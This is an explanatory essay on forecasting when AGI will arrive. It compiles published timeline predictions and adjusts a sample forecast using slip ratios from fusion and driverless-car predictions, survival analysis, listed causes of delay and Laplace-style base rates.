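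Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has shortened his AGI forecast. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he thought in April that AGI was very likely within five years, said in June that it was three to five years away, and said in October that it was two to three. The end of his window therefore moved from 2031 to 2029 in six months, whereas ITER's dates have only moved back.

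Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* has a median forecast of April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. Its criteria, which Manifold's question of the same name copies, include robotic skills and passing a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose the machine.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | The "AGI era" | Now |
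| Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling laws hold |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best people | Probably 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
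| Metaculus | November 2026 | One system that passes several tests, including a robotic one | April 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | Spring 2026 | AI that beats most professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

### A forecast to adjust

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance of happening within two years, 50% within four and 75% within eight. Her median is December 2030. Her 25% date is two years before the median and her 75% date is four years after it, because an event can come much later than expected but can't come before today.

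Real forecasts have the same shape. In mid-2026 the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was about 4.3 years away, with a 50% chance that it would arrive in roughly 1.7 to 10 years. If the invented forecast follows a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve when time is measured in doublings, it also implies a 10% chance of arrival within 13 months and a 90% chance within 15 years.

She applies these figures to two milestones. The capability milestone is an AI that a company would prefer to its best human researchers. The deployment milestone is AI doing half the work that office workers did in 2026.

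### Slip ratios

Twenty of the dated fusion and car predictions have come true or passed their dates. Seven came true, with a median slip ratio of 1.2. Multiplying by that ratio would lengthen a four-year forecast to 4.8 years, but the ratio leaves out the 13 predictions that have not yet come true, including every forecast of fusion power on the grid.

The final ratio of an unfinished case is unknown, but its minimum is still evidence. Takeda and colleagues list a 2016 paper that described commercial fusion electricity as "probably still 10 years away". Its minimum ratio has just reached 1 and will rise by 0.1 for each further year without a commercial plant.

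Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier method, which here means working through the ratios in rising order. At each ratio where an event happened, we take the cases that had lasted that long and find the share still waiting afterwards. Multiplying the shares up to a given ratio gives the estimated proportion of all cases that last beyond it. An unfinished case counts up to its current minimum ratio and is then left out.

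| Slip ratio | Cases that lasted this long | Events at this ratio | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| 1.0 | 19 | 1 | 90% |
| 1.2 | 17 | 2 | 79% |
| 1.6 | 13 | 1 | 73% |
| 2.2 | 8 | 1 | 64% |
| 3.9 | 4 | 1 | 48% |

The share falls below half at 3.9, the National Ignition Facility's ratio, so the median is 3.9 instead of 1.2. That would lengthen a four-year forecast to almost 16 years. But four of the 13 unfinished cases are Elon Musk's, and without them the median falls to 2.2, which would lengthen the forecast to just under nine years.

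Neither figure suits a careful forecaster, because most of the 20 dates came from organizations that were building the machine. Paul Christiano's bet on driverless taxis in ten cities is a closer match. He allowed 7.25 years and it took about ten, a ratio near 1.4. Applying that ratio would lengthen her four-year forecast to 5.5 years.

Forecasts about AI itself have often had ratios below 1. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, in 2030. AI had scored 94% by September 2026, after about a quarter of the time he had allowed. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answers were three to four hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at just over three hours. These forecasts were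 about benchmarks, however, and AI has been slower to take over whole jobs.

She could spread her probability over several ratios, giving 20% to 0.5, 30% to 1, 30% to 1.4 and 20% to 3.9. Applying each ratio to her forecast and taking the weighted average of the four curves gives a median of 5.0 years and a 75% chance by 11.5 years.

### One cause at a time

She can also start from the causes that passed the carry-over test, which leaves out loose definitions, promotional dates and the years spent building each new fusion machine.

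The remaining causes each need a probability and a delay. The probabilities in the table are rough guesses, but most of the delays have some basis:

- OpenAI's internal work lagged about 20 months, or 1.7 years, behind horizons extrapolated from benchmarks.
- Andrej Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implies about two years for each extra nine of reliability.
- Halving the growth in computing power stretches a wait by a third, which adds 1.3 years to four.
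- Regulators in California and Utah have taken months to review products that worked, and approval takes longer where no law allows a product yet.

| Cause | Capability milestone | Deployment milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks overstate ability | 50% chance of 1.7 years | 50% chance of 1.7 years |
| Rare errors | 20% chance of 1 year | 60% chance of 2 years |
| Growth in computing power halves | 25% chance of 1.3 years | 25% chance of 1.3 years |
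| A halt for every leading developer | 10% chance of 2 years | 10% chance of 2 years |
| Regulators must approve particular uses | None | 40% chance of 1 year |
| Average delay | 1.6 years | 3.0 years |

The average delay is the sum of each delay multiplied by its probability. The median is harder to calculate because the delays can occur in any combination. If we treat them as independent and add them to her original curve, the median is 5.8 years for the capability milestone and 7.3 years for the deployment milestone.

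The deployment figure is probably too low. Companies take time to adopt even a product that works, and neither fusion nor driverless cars is good evidence about how long office employers will take. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten describes a forecast that gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. In its central scenario, AI does half of knowledge jobs less than ten years after AGI. The calculation in this example puts only a year and a half between the two milestones.

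### Base rates

A base rate ignores the details of AI and asks how often things of this kind happen. The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that before the first attempt every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. After n attempts and no success:

chance of success on the next attempt = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

chance of at least one success in the next m attempts = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

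AI researchers usually date their field to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting each year since then as a failed attempt at AGI gives n = 70. The chance for 2027 is 1 in 72, or 1.4%, and the chance over four years is 4 ÷ 75, or 5.3%.

The rule has an absurd consequence, which is that researchers in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, replaced that 50% with a more sensible starting figure. He called the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses some general knowledge about technology but no evidence about how close AI is. If p is the chance of success on the first attempt:

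chance of success on the next attempt = 1 ÷ (n + 1 ÷ p)

Setting p to one half gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson chose p by looking at reference classes such as transformative technologies and famous mathematical conjectures. His central figure was 1 in 300, which gives a chance of AGI in the four years after 2026 of 4 ÷ 373, or 1.1%. He also tried counting research effort and computing power instead of years, and his overall estimate in 2021 was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

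The main objection is that the starting year and the reference class determine the answer. With p fixed at one half, changing only the starting year gives very different results:

| Count failures from | Failed years | Chance in the next four years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 5% | 71 years |
| 2012, when neural networks began to dominate AI | 14 | 21% | 15 years |
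| 2020, the release of GPT-3 | 6 | 36% | 7 years |

Counting effort instead of years changes the answer again. If research effort has always grown 20% a year, the next four years will contain about as much effort as the whole history of the field, because the cumulative total will grow by a factor of 1.2^4, or about 2.1. She can't use a formula to decide which count is right.

A base rate also leaves out what researchers have learned, such as what current models can do and how fast they are improving, so she should give it limited weight. If she gives a quarter of her weight to Laplace's rule from 2012 and the rest to her original forecast, her median becomes 5.0 years. Starting the rule from 1956 instead would make it 5.8 years, and starting from 2020 would make it 4.4.

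### Comparing the answers

| Forecast | Chance within two years | Median | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 4 years | 8 years |
| Slip ratios | 23% | 5.0 years | 11.5 years |
| Causes, capability milestone | 8% | 5.8 years | 9.7 years |
| Causes, deployment milestone | 3% | 7.3 years | 11.4 years |
| Base rate from 2012, at a quarter weight | 22% | 5.0 years | 11.8 years |

For the capability milestone, the three medians differ by less than a year. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because she chose the weights and different weights could easily add or remove a year. Averaging the medians gives about 5.3 years, or early 2032.

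The later part of the forecast should move more than the median. Applying slip ratios delays the median by one year, the 75% point by 3.5 years and the 90% point by ten, from 15 years to about 25. A ratio of 3.9 adds about three years to a one-year wait but 23 years to an eight-year wait. Progress may also slow in later years. The AI Futures Project told a reader that longer timelines spread the uncertainty over more years, partly because computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly later on.

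The list of causes misses this effect. It moves the 75% point about as far as the median because it includes only delays that she can name and gives each a fixed length. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, corrected for this in August 2026. The project's model gave Automated Coder, its programming milestone, a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He cut these to 60% and 80%, partly to account for "unknown unknowns". That nearly doubled the chance of arrival after January 2035 but raised the chance of arrival after January 2030 by only a third.

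The list also removes too much early probability. It cuts the chance of reaching the milestone within two years from 25% to 8%, because it adds the same 1.7 years for misleading benchmarks however fast AI is improving. If AI improves fast enough to reach the milestone in a year, the lag behind benchmarks would probably be shorter too, so the estimates of 22% and 23% are more believable.

The AI Futures Project's record shows why a forecaster should keep some early probability. Eli Lifland had lengthened an earlier model's median for a similar programming milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and in August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. In November METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times, a pace that had less than a 4% probability in even their most aggressive model.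 All of them now expect a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. They may have overreacted to one report, but forecasters can fail to foresee fast progress as well as obstacles.

### Delays the forecast already includes

Slip ratios, causes and base rates are three ways to estimate the same delay, so she should average them. Applying them one after another would add 1.0, 1.8 and 1.0 years, giving a median of 7.8 years, and would count some of the delay more than once. For example, Christiano's ratio of 1.4 already includes the effects of rare errors and slow permits, and a list of causes would add them again.

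She could make the same mistake with a single adjustment. Suppose her four years consist of three years of technical work and a one-year allowance for funding trouble. If she then reads about the fusion budget cuts and adds a year, she has allowed two years for the same problem. Multiplying the original four years by 1.4 also lengthens the allowance and gives 5.6 years. Multiplying only the technical work gives 4.2 years, or 5.2 with the allowance added.

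She should therefore check what a published forecast assumes before she lengthens it. The August forecasts from the AI Futures Project assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so adding time to them for a government halt doesn't count anything twice. But adding time to Halstead's figures for unknown technical obstacles would count those obstacles twice. Metaculus forecasters predict when the event will actually happen, and the question's page lists a loss of funding among the factors that could delay it. Their April 2030 date therefore probably includes some allowance for a funding cut already.

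### What should change the estimate

Her median will move later just because time passes. If two years pass without the event, her original forecast implies a remaining wait of about 3.5 years, not two. If four years pass without it, the forecast implies another four. She could say "four years away" in 2026 and again in 2030 without contradicting herself, so a date that keeps receding does not prove a forecaster was careless.

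Other observations should move it further. These would justify a shorter estimate:

- Time horizons on companies' internal work grow faster than horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, so the 20-month lag shrinks.
- An AI produces work that Epoch AI would accept from an employee on most of its tasks.
- Outside evaluators publish the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, and it confirms that AI caused most of the acceleration.
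- An AI trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 works out general relativity, a test that Hassabis has proposed, according to Kanchwala.

These would justify a longer one:

- Large technology companies buy fewer chips than in the previous year.
- OpenAI's pretraining loss returns to its old rate of improvement, and scores on broad capability tests slow down with it.
- Companies still need people to check most AI work a year after a model passes their tests. This affects the deployment milestone more than the capability milestone.
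- Governments or the leading companies agree to slow down. In September Amodei called the pace of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026).
- 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher. Suppose she now gives equal weight to a view that puts the chance of one by then at 70% and a view that puts it at 10%. The weight on the first view should fall to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%.
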